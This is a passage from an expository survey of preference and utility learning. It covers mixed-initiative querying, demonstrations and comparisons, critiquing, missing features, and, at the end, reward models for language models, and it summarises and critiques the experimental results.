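The utility of a stock is the average of u(r) over its past returns r, where u is an increasing curve made of straight segments. Suppose one stock always returns 0 per cent, and another returns 5 per cent or −5 per cent equally often. If the investor clicks the first before the second, then u(0) must be at least the average of u(5%) and u(−5%), so u bends downward and she dislikes risk. This condition is linear in the heights of the curve, even though the curve is not a straight line. After each set of clicks,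 the system considers the curves that fit the new comparisons and picks the one closest to the previous curve. If some clicks may be mistakes, it allows violations but penalizes them, much like the ranking SVM.

Wei and Liu tested this on 463 stocks and one simulated investor over 580 rounds. Without click errors, the eight stocks the system ranked highest were on average 0.9 places from their true ranks. When half of the click sequences contained an error, they were 2.3 places off. A standard rule that weighs average return against variance and ignores clicks was 14.7 places off.

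The lists the system actually displayed were less accurate because it included some stocks at random to learn more. At the highest error rate, they were 15.6 places off on average, slightly worse than the rule that ignores clicks. Wei and Liu nevertheless describe their system as the best at every error rate. No real investors have used it yet, and the simulated investor considered all eight stocks before clicking. A real person may skip a stock because she didn't notice it, and the system would record a preference she doesn't have.

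### Small, mistaken and missing corrections

If each correction closes only a tenth of the gap, the bound after 1,600 rounds is 0.5 instead of 0.1, and getting the bound down to 0.1 takes 40,000 rounds. The effect may be smaller in practice. In the simulations by Shivaswamy and Joachims, regret at α = 0.1 was much less than ten times the regret at α = 1. They point out that on the search data the simulated user often gave better corrections than α = 0.1 required.

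Mistakes matter most once the learner is doing well, because when it already offers the best option, any change makes things worse. If a user replaces that option one time in ten with something 0.1 worse, the average error is 0.01, and for α = 0.5 the bound never falls below 0.02. In the simulations with noisy relevance ratings, the regret on the search data also levelled off above zero. Surprisingly, it was slightly higher when the simulated user looked through 25 results instead of 10. With more results, she was more likely to pick some that were mistakenly rated too high.

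The theory also assumes that the features capture everything the user cares about. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) aims to relax this assumption.

Finally, people can only return what they find, which can also keep romances out of a list of movies. In coactive learning, this problem can stop the learning altogether. If a site shows only minivans on its front page and the buyer doesn't look further, she won't correct an offer of the black minivan C, even though the red sports car A would be worth 2 more to her. The algorithm changes its weights only when someone corrects it, so it will keep offering C, just as it would if she were satisfied.

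## What is gained when the learner and the user share the choice of queries?

A website that only waits for corrections can get stuck on the black minivan C, but a single question comparing C with the red sports car A would solve the problem. If the site chooses every question, the buyer can't bring up anything it hasn't asked about.

Mixed-initiative methods combine the two kinds of feedback. They differ in who chooses which options the feedback concerns and who chooses when it is given.

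| Arrangement | Content | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| User first, then learner | the user chooses at the start, the learner afterwards | the learner takes over when the user's turn ends |
| Alternation | both choose, in turn | every contribution from the user triggers a question |
| Questions under set conditions | both choose | the learner decides when to ask |
| Questions on invitation | both choose | the user decides when the learner may ask |

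### How many examples it takes to teach a rule

*The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* (Suh, Zhu and Amershi, 2016) calculates how much feedback the first arrangement can save. Its results are about classification, in which a person labels single items as acceptable or unacceptable, and don't cover comparisons or utilities.

Suppose a buyer will accept any car that costs $19,000 or less, and prices run from $10,000 to $30,000 in whole dollars. The learner knows that she has a limit but not what it is. If the learner asks all the questions, it can halve the remaining range each time and find the limit after 14 or 15 questions. But the buyer knows her limit, so she can teach it to the learner with two examples, one car at $19,000 that she would accept and one at $19,001 that she would not.

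Suh and colleagues write AL for the number of questions an active learner needs. The teaching dimension, TD, is the size of the smallest set of labeled examples that eliminates every rule more than ε away from the correct one. TD is never larger than AL, because an active learner's questions and their answers are themselves labeled examples that teach the rule. For a price limit on a continuous scale, TD is 2 however small ε is, while AL grows like log(1/ε).

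The learner needs more questions when the acceptable items fill only a narrow range, with unacceptable items on both sides. Suppose a buyer accepts only cars between $1,260 and $1,360, in a market that runs from $500 to $1,500. Four examples are enough to teach this range: $1,259, $1,260, $1,360 and $1,361. A learner that asks the questions must first find any acceptable price, a phase Suh and colleagues call blind search. It tries $1,000, then $750 and $1,250, then the midpoints of the remaining gaps, and gets its first "yes" on question 14, at about $1,312. It then needs 12 more questions to find the two ends of the range by halving, so AL is 26. If the acceptable range covers a share p of the scale, blind search can take up to 2/p questions, so a range only $10 wide could take 200.

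In their mixed-initiative method, the user may give up to TD examples of her own choice. The active learner then takes over, starting from whatever she has provided, and asks questions until it is sure of the rule. The benefit depends on how well she teaches:

- An optimal teacher gives exactly the smallest sufficient set of examples.
- A seed teacher gives at least one acceptable item from every acceptable region.
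- A naive teacher does neither. She might label $600, $610, $620 and $630 as unacceptable.

The table gives the largest number of labels each arrangement can need, with the figures for the price range in brackets. AL_B is the part of AL used for blind search.

| Who chooses | Optimal teacher | Seed teacher | Naive teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner only | AL (26) | AL (26) | AL (26) |
| User only | TD (4) | no limit | no limit |
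| User first, then learner | TD (4) | TD + AL − AL_B (16) | TD + AL (30) |

A user who teaches alone may never give enough examples, however long she continues. Under the mixed method, even the worst teacher wastes at most TD labels. Since TD is no larger than AL, the number of labels the learner would need by itself, the total is at most twice AL. These guarantees assume that the user makes no labeling mistakes and that the learner knows TD, so it can end her turn in time.

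### The price experiment

Suh and colleagues then recruited 481 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked them to teach these two rules to an imaginary robot. The figures below are for people who received no training in how to teach.

| Who chose the examples | Price limit | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| Learner only | 14 labels | 26 labels |
| User first, then learner | 6.6 labels on average | 13.1 labels on average |
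| User only | 39.5% stopped too early | 59.5% stopped too early |

Sharing the choice of queries halved the number of labels and kept people from stopping before the robot had learned the rule. Half of the people in the mixed condition taught the price limit with the minimum of two examples, compared with 32 per cent of those who taught alone. Part of this difference comes from the cap on the user's turn, since 8 of the 20 people who taught alone and began with a perfect set of examples for the price limit went on to add more.

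Several people commented that they thought the robot also needed a typical example from the middle of the acceptable range, which explains some of the waste. More people taught optimally after seeing a perfect set of examples for a different price. For the price range, a step-by-step explanation helped more than examples did.

Fewer labels don't necessarily mean less work. On the price-range task, people who chose their own examples produced 2.8 labels a minute and people who answered the robot's questions produced 17.3, but the two groups spent about the same time, 56.5 and 63 seconds. Choosing examples seemed to make people more careful, since they mislabeled 2.2 per cent of the items they chose and 4 per cent of those the robot asked about.

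The analysis leaves out the 59 people who mislabeled anything, because the theory assumes perfect labels. Only 20 people remained in the learner-led condition for the price range, compared with 31 and 37 in the other two, so a long series of questions may have caused many of the mistakes. A real system would have to handle such mistakes.

All participants in the experiment were also told exactly which prices to accept. Someone who knows those prices to the dollar can be an optimal teacher, but people shopping for a car rarely know their own preferences that precisely.

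### Where a hint should help most

Suh and colleagues' results suggest when a user's initiative should be most valuable. Because their work did not cover utilities, any conclusion about utilities is an inference, and it depends on whether the utility has isolated peaks.

If the utility is linear and the options vary continuously, the options above any given utility all lie on one side of a flat surface, so they form a single region. The learner can start anywhere and work out which direction is better, without searching blindly. An optimal teacher could still save the learner some questions. For example, a car buyer whose weight on boot space is 0.7 could volunteer one comparison showing that the weight is above 0.69 and another showing that it is below 0.71. But to construct those comparisons, she would have to know the weight, which is what the learner is trying to find out.

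A kernelized utility can have several peaks, like Alice's three favourite room temperatures. In the worst case, the utility is flat except for one peak that covers a fifth of the range of each feature. With two features, there are 25 cells of that size in which the peak could be. With ten features, there are almost 10 million. Until the learner tries an option on the peak, every comparison is between equally good options, so the user's answers are random. The user can end this search immediately by naming one option she likes, without knowing anything about her weights. The learner can then use comparisons to find the best option nearby.

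A user who names an option helps the learner as a seed teacher does, with the same limitation. A seed teacher must name an example from every region, but a real user may know of only one. The learner should therefore keep asking about some options far from the one she named. Her example saves fewer queries when the utility rises gradually towards its peak, because the learner then gets useful answers about options further from the peak.

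### When should the learner ask?

Suh and colleagues let the user lead only at the start and leave other arrangements to future work. An earlier study, *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), compared the other three arrangements in experiments with real people. It also dealt with classification.

In the study, 24 people taught concepts to a robot called Simon using coloured paper shapes. A "house", for example, was a pink triangle above a square, in any sizes. The teacher put one shape above another and either told Simon whether the result was a house or tested the robot by asking. There were 552 possible arrangements. Simon kept track of all the rules that fit the examples so far. When it asked a question, it chose an arrangement on which those rules disagreed most.

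Everyone taught in four modes:

1. Simon never asked anything.
2. Simon asked a question after every labeled example.
3. Simon asked only if the last example had taught him nothing, or if more than 80 per cent of the possible arrangements would teach him nothing.
4. Simon asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

When Simon could not ask questions, only 6 of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. All three modes with questions led to significantly more accurate learning. Cakmak and colleagues found no significant difference among these modes, so at least in this task, who decided when Simon asked mattered little for accuracy.

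People also judged Simon's progress more accurately when he asked questions. When he asked none, they overestimated what he knew, so they stopped teaching too early. The questions did not save any time overall, though, because people who were asked them underestimated what Simon knew and kept teaching after he had learned the concept.

The timing did affect how people felt about the interaction. On a scale from 1 (the teacher had complete control) to 7 (Simon had complete control), they rated the mode with constant questions at 4.46, close to equal control. They felt more in control when Simon asked only under set conditions, and even more when it waited for an invitation. Some people liked the constant questions because they didn't have to think, while others felt bombarded.

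Two-thirds of the 24 people preferred invitations to set conditions. If people had no preference between the two, a split at least this uneven would happen about 15 per cent of the time. People also taught a different concept in each mode, so some may have chosen the mode whose concept they found easier. The comparison with the mode without questions has a similar problem, because that mode always came first and people had more practice by the time they used the others.

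Teachers were free to ignore Simon's questions. They answered the largest share when he asked constantly, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to answer a larger share when he asked less often. One reason is that Simon could ask for only one of the two shapes to be changed at a time, so he sometimes had to ask an uninformative question to get to a useful one. Uninformative questions made up a larger share of his questions in the modes where he asked less often, and people noticed them and often refused to answer. The teachers may also have been following their own plan by the time he asked, and a late question would have interrupted it.

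### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

DemPref applies the "user first" arrangement to utilities. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) developed it for robots. The user first demonstrates a movement, for example by steering the robot's arm with a keyboard. The learner then shows the user pairs of movements and asks which movement in each pair is better.

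The utility is linear, and the learner keeps a probability distribution over the weights w. Demonstrations x₁, x₂, … set the starting distribution:

b₀(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(β Σ w·φ(xᵢ))

P(w) is the distribution before any feedback. The number β says how far to trust the demonstrations, and at β = 0 the learner ignores them. (The formula leaves out a normalizing factor that in general depends on w, so it is an approximation.)

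Suppose the car buyer's weight on boot space is either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability, and she points to a car she likes, which has boot space 8 and fuel economy 4. Its utility is 6.8 under the first weight and 5.2 under the second. With β = 0.5, the first weight becomes e^(0.5 × 1.6) ≈ 2.2 times as likely as the second, so its probability rises from 50 to 69 per cent. The learner then chooses comparisons by information gain and updates the distribution after each answer.

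Is this the right order? Bıyık and colleagues present a theorem that demonstrations followed by chosen questions provide at least as much information as the reverse. The proof splits the total information into two parts:

I(w; demonstrations and answers) = I(w; demonstrations) + I(w; answers, given the demonstrations)

The first part is the same in either order, but the second can benefit only if the learner sees the demonstrations before choosing its questions, because it can then avoid asking about what they already made clear.

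This argument is sound for a single question, because the learner picks the question with the largest second part. It has a gap for a series of questions, because the learner picks each one greedily and a greedy series can provide less information than another, as in the earlier example of the buyer who wants either a sports car or a minivan. The proof doesn't rule out that the questions chosen without the demonstrations form a better series.

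The theorem also assumes that a demonstration is equally informative whenever the user gives it. A user who has already watched the robot make several movements might give a better demonstration than one who has seen none. The theorem does not cover corrections either, because a user's correction depends on what the learner has offered.

In simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, putting the demonstration first was consistently better on all four tasks, but only slightly. Bıyık and colleagues used only one demonstration because more would have made the differences even smaller. They did not test the order with people.

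Having at least one demonstration mattered much more. In three simulated tasks, a learner with one demonstration and 10 questions did as well as a learner with no demonstration and 20 to 35 questions. But on a robot-arm task that was hard to demonstrate well, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one.

Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach for a target while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions, and a standard method that learned from five demonstrations alone. They thought the robot did the task significantly better after DemPref and preferred that method for future use. Many had struggled to steer the arm, and in several cases the standard method put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that the robot didn't reach for the target.

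People did not find DemPref easier to use. The study shows that questions can make up for poor demonstrations, but not that the demonstrations helped, because no participant taught the robot with questions alone.

### Helping users say what they want

In all these experiments, the researchers told people what to teach. But someone looking for a home has to work out her own preferences, often while finding out what is available. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, studied students in Switzerland who were looking for housing.

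They argue that direct questions can produce misleading answers. Suppose a student wants an unfurnished place and doesn't care whether it is a room, a studio or an apartment. If a housing website asks which type she prefers, she may say "apartment", because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. The site then ranks apartments above an unfurnished studio that would have suited her better.

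Their system therefore shows the student some homes and lets her volunteer whatever preferences come to mind, instead of asking her questions. She gives each preference, such as "less than 600 francs", a weight from 1 to 5. The utility of a home is the sum of the weights of the preferences it satisfies. The system's initiative lies in choosing which homes to show. Half are the best matches so far, and the other half are meant to remind her of preferences she hasn't mentioned.

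A good suggestion is a home that would become the best match if the student stated one more preference. Say she has mentioned only low rent, and the cheapest home is a furnished room 17 minutes from the university. For 200 francs more, there is an unfurnished studio five minutes away. The system assumes a 50 per cent chance that she has an unstated preference about each of type, distance and furniture. If she does, the probabilities that it would put the studio ahead of all the cheaper homes are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. The probability that at least one unstated preference would do so is

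1 − (1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.25) = 0.49

This is the highest value of any home on the list, so the system shows her the studio. If she then says that she wants to live close to the university, the system learns a preference it had not asked about.

In a simulation with 200 random options, suggestions of this kind led users to state about 90 per cent of their preferences, compared with 54 per cent for a deliberately varied selection and 5 per cent for a random one. But the test favours the method, because the simulated users stated a preference exactly when the theory predicts they would.

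The evidence from real students is more convincing. Viappiani and colleagues put two versions of the system online and recorded 63 active users. Those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial ones, while those who saw only the best matches added 0.64 in about the same number of rounds. In a second study, 40 students used the system and then searched the whole database for their real favourite. Suggestions raised the share who had already found it with the system by up to 78 per cent, with about the same effort.

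### Letting users move the limits

Active-MoSH shares control in a similar way when every option involves a trade-off between several objectives. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, designed it for decisions such as planning radiation treatment for cervical cancer. A clinician might set a soft bound (a target) of covering more than 95 per cent of the tumour with radiation, and a hard bound (a limit she insists on) of at least 90 per cent. For the bladder, her soft bound might be a dose below 513 centigrays and her hard bound a dose below 601.

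In each round, the system shows the clinician a few treatment plans, and she chooses one bound to change and how far to move it. The system then chooses which plans to show her next. It treats the bounds she sets as noisy evidence of the bounds she really wants. It also assumes that she now prefers the plans closest to the new bound, and uses that ranking to update its estimate of how much each objective matters to her. This assumption can be wrong, because a clinician who lowers the limit for the bladder may be happiest with a plan far below it.

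A user who sets bounds can also exclude good options without knowing it. The system therefore relaxes one bound slightly and looks for plans that might improve on the best one so far. If it finds any, it can show them to her.

Chen and colleagues tested Active-MoSH with 21 people recruited online, who chose AI-generated magazine covers to match a given balance of realism and vivid colour. After two rounds, people had found better covers with Active-MoSH than with pairwise comparisons or full rankings, though both differences were only just significant. The difference from partial rankings was not significant. People rated Active-MoSH as more expressive than the other methods (4.25 out of 5, compared with 2.58 to 3.58), but also as taking more mental effort (3.75, compared with 2.25 to 3.00).

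The researchers also asked an expert to plan treatments for three past patients, with 30 minutes for each. A score of 1 meant a plan was as good as the one doctors had approved at the time. Plans made with Active-MoSH averaged 1.11, while those made with comparisons or rankings averaged about 0.8. When there are six objectives to balance, moving a limit plausibly gives the system more information than picking one of two plans. But one expert and three patients are too few to show how large the advantage is.

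### Sharing control with a kernelized utility

A user's hints are most valuable for kernelized utilities, because these can have isolated peaks. However, the systems that learned people's preferences in these studies all use simpler utilities. DemPref's utility is linear, and the housing system adds up weights. Active-MoSH uses Gaussian processes to predict the results of each treatment plan, but the user's utility has a fixed form with a few unknown parameters.

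In 2005, Domshlak and Joachims named active learning for mixed-initiative elicitation, using their kernel over combinations of attributes, as a topic for future work. The 2007 version of their paper no longer lists it as future work. In that version, they suggested that a mix of comparisons and general statements might offer the best balance of usability and performance, but their experiments tested the two separately.

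Later work has developed several parts of a mixed-initiative system with kernelized utilities. The mini-golf study combined a Gaussian process with questions chosen by the learner, and coactive learning can use a kernel with corrections chosen by the user. One model can easily use both kinds of feedback, because a correction is also a comparison.

Bıyık and colleagues write that adding demonstrations to their Gaussian process method might not be straightforward, but the calculation is simple if we make the same approximation as in DemPref. Showing the learner an option x₁ then raises the expected utility of every option x by βK(x, x₁). If Alice says she likes 20 °C, with β = 1 and a length-scale of 1.5 °C, the expected utility rises by 1 at 20 °C, 0.80 at 21 °C and only 0.004 at 25 °C. The learner would start its search near the peak she named, with almost no information about her other peaks.

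However, this approximation leaves the variance unchanged everywhere, so the learner's uncertainty about 20 °C would be the same as before Alice spoke. The normalizing factor that DemPref drops would reduce the variance, but calculating it requires summing a term for every option she could have shown. This is easy for a list of temperatures but very hard for all the possible movements of a robot arm.

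## What if the user cares about something the learner has no feature for?

Suppose a website lists two black minivans with the same price, boot space and fuel economy. One, Q, is quiet on the motorway, and the other, L, is loud. The buyer has driven both and prefers Q, but the site doesn't record noise.

The two cars have the same description, so K(Q, x) = K(L, x) for every car x. A kernelized utility is a weighted sum of these values, so U(Q) = U(L) whatever the weights are. A Gaussian process also gives the two cars equal utility. Its variance for the difference in utility is K(Q, Q) + K(L, L) − 2K(Q, L) = 0, so it assigns probability 1 to her being indifferent before she has answered anything, and that probability stays at 1 however often she picks Q.

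A kernel cannot supply an attribute that nobody recorded. It can help with the buyer who likes red sports cars and black minivans because the site recorded both type and colour, and the linear learner lacked only their combination.

Missing attributes are often harder to spot than this, because they tend to correlate with recorded ones. If diesel cars are usually louder, the learner can predict many of the buyer's answers correctly by putting a negative weight on diesel, but it will then underrate every quiet diesel. People use substitutes too. Viappiani and colleagues point out that someone who can't state a preference about quality may instead ask for a manufacturer with a good reputation.

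### Asking why

In *Coactive Critiquing*, Teso, Dragone and Passerini let the learner acquire features from the user's explanations. They start from coactive learning, in which the user corrects each offer, and add a second question:

1. Offer the option with the highest score under the current features and weights.
2. Receive the user's improved option, and add the pair to the list of comparisons.
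3. Check whether any weight vector ranks every pair on the list correctly.
4. If none does, ask why the improved option is better. Turn the critique into a new feature with a weight of zero.
5. Update the weights as in the Preference Perceptron, including the new feature.

The site has two sports cars in odd weeks and two minivans in even weeks. The buyer corrects a black sports car to a red one and a red minivan to a black one. No weighted sum of the features fits both corrections, so the learner asks her why. She says she dislikes red on a minivan, and the learner adds "red minivan" as a feature. After at most three more corrections, the weights are 1 on "red" and −2 on "red minivan", and the site always offers the car she prefers. The kernel s + s² needed only the first two corrections and no explanation, but its weights are harder to read.

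The learner asks even sooner with Q and L. If it offers L and the buyer returns Q, the difference vector is zero, so no weights can give it a positive score. She explains that Q is quieter. But to use "quiet" as a feature, the learner needs to know how noisy every other car is, and she has compared only Q and L. Teso and colleagues assume an interface that translates each critique into a function the program can compute for any option. In their experiments, the program could compute every acquired feature from recorded data, so they tested missing combinations and totals, but not attributes that nobody had recorded.

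### What a missing feature does to the regret bound

Let ηₜ be the part of the user's gain in round t that comes from features the learner doesn't yet have. If moving from L to Q is worth 0.4 to the buyer, all of it because of noise, then ηₜ = 0.4. ηₜ can also be negative when a correction makes the option worse on a missing feature.

The proof is the one for coactive learning with one change. The learned weights are a sum of differences in the acquired features only, so w*·w_{T+1} now equals the user's total gain minus Σ ηₜ. The limit on how fast the weights grow still holds. A new feature starts with a weight of zero, so at the time of the update the offered option still has the highest score. The result is

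REG_T ≤ 2R‖w*‖/(α√T) + (1/αT) Σ (ξₜ + ηₜ)

If missing features account for 0.05 of the gain in an average round and α = 0.5, the bound never falls below 0.1 when the user makes no errors. Asking for the most important reason removes the largest part of ηₜ. How quickly the user's explanations reduce the total depends on how well she can explain herself, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Results with simulated users

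In the first test, the options were the 10,000 points of a grid, and each of the 50 features recorded whether a point lay inside a particular rectangle. The simulated users made the smallest change that improved the offer, so each correction gave the learner little help. When asked why they had made a change, they were more likely to name features that contributed more to the improvement.

Coactive Critiquing started with two features and reached zero median loss after 41 rounds, when it had about 30. A coactive learner with all 50 features from the start needed 11 rounds. Learners with a fixed random selection of 20 to 80 per cent of the features never reached zero median loss. Coactive Critiquing overtook the 80 per cent learner after 18 rounds, when it had 14 features.

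The second test was planning trips between ten Italian cities, with features such as total cost and time spent travelling. From round 50 on, Coactive Critiquing did about as well as a learner with 60 per cent of the features, although it had acquired only about 20 features to the other's 75 or so. Learners with 60 per cent or more of the features improved faster than Coactive Critiquing at first.

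A few features that the user chose can thus be more useful than many random ones, as expected when the simulated user knows exactly which features matter to her. But answering the questions takes effort. To go from two features to about 30 in 41 rounds, the learner has to ask "why?" in roughly two rounds out of three, and the user also has to make a correction in every round. The study included no real people, who might lose patience or run out of reasons.

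The test for when to ask is vulnerable to user error. If the buyer returns the wrong car even once, her answers may contradict each other in ways that no feature can resolve. The check in step 3 then fails in every later round, and the learner keeps asking why. Teso and colleagues did not see this happen, and a more elaborate test that allowed for noise did no better, but their simulated users made only small errors.

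The test can also fail to detect that a needed feature is missing. A learner with 25 features can find weights to fit any 25 comparisons whose difference vectors are linearly independent, whatever the user's real reasons were. A flexible kernel makes this worse. Domshlak and Joachims's kernel can fit any ranking of options whose descriptions differ, so the test would fail only if the buyer's answers ranked the descriptions in a cycle, or if she chose between two cars with identical descriptions. Until then, the learner would attribute her dislike of noise to whatever else the loud cars have in common.

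### Reminding people of preferences they haven't stated

Coactive Critiquing queries the user only after a contradiction. The housing system of Viappiani and colleagues instead shows suggestions in every round. In their second study, 40 students used the system both with and without suggestions, and the table shows what share found their favourite home in each case.

| Order of use | First version | Second version |
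|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then without | 72% | 67% |

The reported 78 per cent improvement is the rise from 45 to 80 per cent. Practice could explain some of it, although the other group didn't improve on its second attempt. Comparing the two groups on their first attempt rules out practice and still favours suggestions, by 72 per cent to 45. With about 20 students in each group, that is a difference of five or six people.

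Among the students who missed their favourite the first time, 83 per cent of those who then stated more preferences found it on the second attempt, compared with 45 per cent of the others. Stating more preferences therefore seems to help. But the system chooses its suggestions by comparing recorded attributes, so it can remind a student that she cares about the distance to the university, but it cannot pick out a home because the neighbours are quiet.

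### When the user's word has no fixed definition

A buyer may say that she wants a safe car. A parent might mean child restraints and airbags, while someone who drives fast might mean good brakes. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, learn what the user means by such a word and how much she values it at the same time. In their model,

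U(x) = r(x) + b × c(x)

where r(x) is a weighted sum of catalogue attributes, c(x) is 1 if the user would call x safe and 0 otherwise, and b is the value she places on safety. The learner can ask her to compare two cars or ask whether she considers a particular car safe. It recommends the car with the smallest worst-case regret over all the weights and definitions that fit her answers.

Say a hatchback is worth 6 to her and an estate car 5, before counting safety. She has called the estate safe and might also consider the hatchback safe. The learner's bounds on b, the value safety adds, are 2 and 4. If it recommends the hatchback, the regret could be as high as 5 + 4 − 6 = 3. If it recommends the estate, the regret is at most 1, so it recommends the estate. Asking whether the hatchback is safe would determine which car is better, without the learner having to find out what "safe" means in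 general. If she says yes, the hatchback is better by 1, and if she says no, the estate is better by at least 1.

It helps to learn the weights and the definition together because part of the definition may not affect the choice. If safety requires side airbags and no car in the buyer's price range has them, the rest of her definition is irrelevant. The best-performing method computes how much of the worst-case regret comes from the weights and how much from the definition, then asks about whichever contributes more.

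In simulations with 20 yes-or-no attributes, this method halved the worst-case regret in about 12 questions. The actual loss fell much faster, to about 2 per cent of its initial value after 10 questions. In a larger test, methods that aimed to learn the complete definition first did significantly worse. But a method that merely gave priority to questions about the definition did nearly as well, so how the questions are mixed seems to matter less than stopping early. The simulated users never made mistakes.

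Boutilier and colleagues assume that a word like "safe" can be defined by combining catalogue attributes. In their tests the definition was always a conjunction, such as "side airbags and good brakes". A kernel over conjunctions already has a feature for that combination, but asking the user about it directly spares the learner from having to find it among billions of others. For features that the catalogue can't define, such as beauty, they recommend predicting the user's opinion from other people's ratings.

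### Where the values of a new feature come from

Naming a feature only helps if the learner can then work out its value for other options. Sometimes the information it needs is available but missing from the feature list. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a robot that can't explain a person's corrections asks her to teach it a new feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) tests whether non-experts can teach features this way. The person moves the robot's arm, starting where the feature is strongly present, and the robot learns the feature from the positions of its joints and nearby objects.

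For cars, the information may be in written reviews. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, have a language model describe how pairs of texts differ, group the descriptions into features, and estimate each text's score on each feature. The method recovered all 16 relevant features that they had planted in 200 artificial cover letters. But the features come from the language model's descriptions of how the texts differ, and those differences may not be what a particular buyer cares about.

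Language models can also translate a user's own words into features. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) uses one to name features missing from a robot's utility. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which can add a feature, broaden one (from "laptop" to "electronic devices", for example) or remove one. In simulations with five successive corrections, FLEX kept performing well, while a method that only added features got worse because irrelevant ones accumulated. Twelve people who tried both methods rated FLEX significantly higher at understanding what they meant.

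Coactive Critiquing never removes a feature, so it might run into the same trouble with real users. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense and breaks down for unusual preferences. It also assumes that each object comes with a written list of properties, so someone still has to measure how loud the cars are if nobody has done so.

### A richer kernel, a new feature or more noise?

When a utility fits the user's answers badly, the designer can use a richer kernel, look for a new feature, or assume that the user makes more mistakes. The pattern of the user's answers can help the designer choose.

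| Pattern in the answers | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| She answers the same question differently each time | mistakes or near-ties | noisier response model |
| Her answers are stable and depend only on recorded attributes, but no weighted sum fits | missing combination | richer kernel or a product of features |
| Her answers are stable but differ between cars with the same description | missing attribute | new feature |

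To find out whether a richer kernel could help, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a model with the best possible prediction from the same features:

completeness = (error of guessing − error of the model) / (error of guessing − lowest possible error)

Suppose guessing gets 50 per cent of comparisons wrong and a linear utility gets 30 per cent wrong. If the lowest possible error is 28 per cent, the linear utility is 91 per cent complete, and a kernel can reduce the error by at most two percentage points. If the lowest possible error is 12 per cent, the linear utility is only 53 per cent complete, and a kernel is worth trying.

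Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the lowest possible error by making a separate prediction for every combination of features in the data. This takes far more answers per combination than one buyer will give. A flexible model can give a rough estimate instead. The language models in the heart transplant study served this purpose, and they predicted no better than the linear utility.

High completeness doesn't show whether the remaining errors come from a missing attribute or from the user's mistakes. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have a robot estimate how closely a person's behaviour follows the best weights it can find. If the fit is poor for all weights, the robot concludes that it lacks a feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* uses the same test to decide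 when to ask for a new feature. But a careless person would produce a poor fit too. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can also mistake a missing feature for slight noise, and they expect this more often when the model is flexible.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when people answer a question once, anonymously, and have to pick a side, an even split can mean three things. Everyone may be answering at random, half may firmly prefer each option, or nobody may have a preference. Asking the same people again separates random answers from firm ones, and allowing them to answer "no preference" shows when they have none.

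The same reasoning should work for one buyer and many pairs of cars. Suppose she compares red sports cars with black ones that are otherwise the same on paper, and chooses red half the time. If she is indifferent, her answers to a repeated question will differ half the time. Suppose instead that she picks the quieter car 95 per cent of the time, and that the red car is quieter in half the pairs. Her answers about two different pairs will still disagree half the time, but her answers about the same pair will disagree only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 per cent of the time. The difference between these two rates shows that an attribute is missing. The repeats should be well spaced, so that she doesn't answer from memory.

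The amount of noise may also vary from question to question. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) assumes that people make more mistakes when the trade-off is harder. Its model captured 70 per cent of the predictable variation in choices between options with several attributes, and over 90 per cent in choices between lotteries. A designer who assumed equal noise on every question might mistake this pattern of errors for a non-linear utility.

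Sometimes the learner already has the right feature, but the user paid little attention to it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies people who neglect a feature when demonstrating a task to a robot, such as how close the robot comes to a person. The learner discards what the demonstrations implied about the neglected feature, asks comparison questions that target it, and tells the user to focus on it. In a user study, both the targeted questions and telling users what to focus on significantly improved the learned utility.

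None of these remedies helps if the buyer's preferences consistently form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because no utility function can represent them. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops statistical tests for such cycles when comparisons also record how strong each preference is, and reports substantial violations of transitivity in real data.

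## How do these methods carry over to language models?

For a language model, each option is a response to a prompt, and the utility function is usually a reward model. The most common design, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a small linear layer to an existing language model. The network reads the prompt and the response, and the linear layer turns its hidden state (its internal list of numbers) at the last token into a single score. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) writes this score as a product of the hidden state and a weight vector:

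U(x) = w·h(x)

Here x is the prompt and response together, and h(x) is the hidden state. Developers usually train the model by maximizing the Bradley–Terry likelihood of people's comparisons.

### A linear layer on learned features

If h were fixed, the reward model would be an ordinary linear utility, and training it would be logistic regression on the difference vectors h(A) − h(B). But h can be a very non-linear function of the text, so a reward model, like a kernelized utility, can represent preferences that a weighted sum of the original features cannot.

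The buyer in the earlier example likes the red sports car best, then the black sports car, the black minivan and the red minivan. A small network could learn a hidden feature max(0, sports car + red − 1), which is 1 for a red sports car and 0 for the other three cars. Weights of 1 on "sports car", −1 on "red" and 2 on the hidden feature then give the four cars utilities of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which matches her order. As with a kernel, nobody has to specify the combination of "sports car" and "red" in advance.

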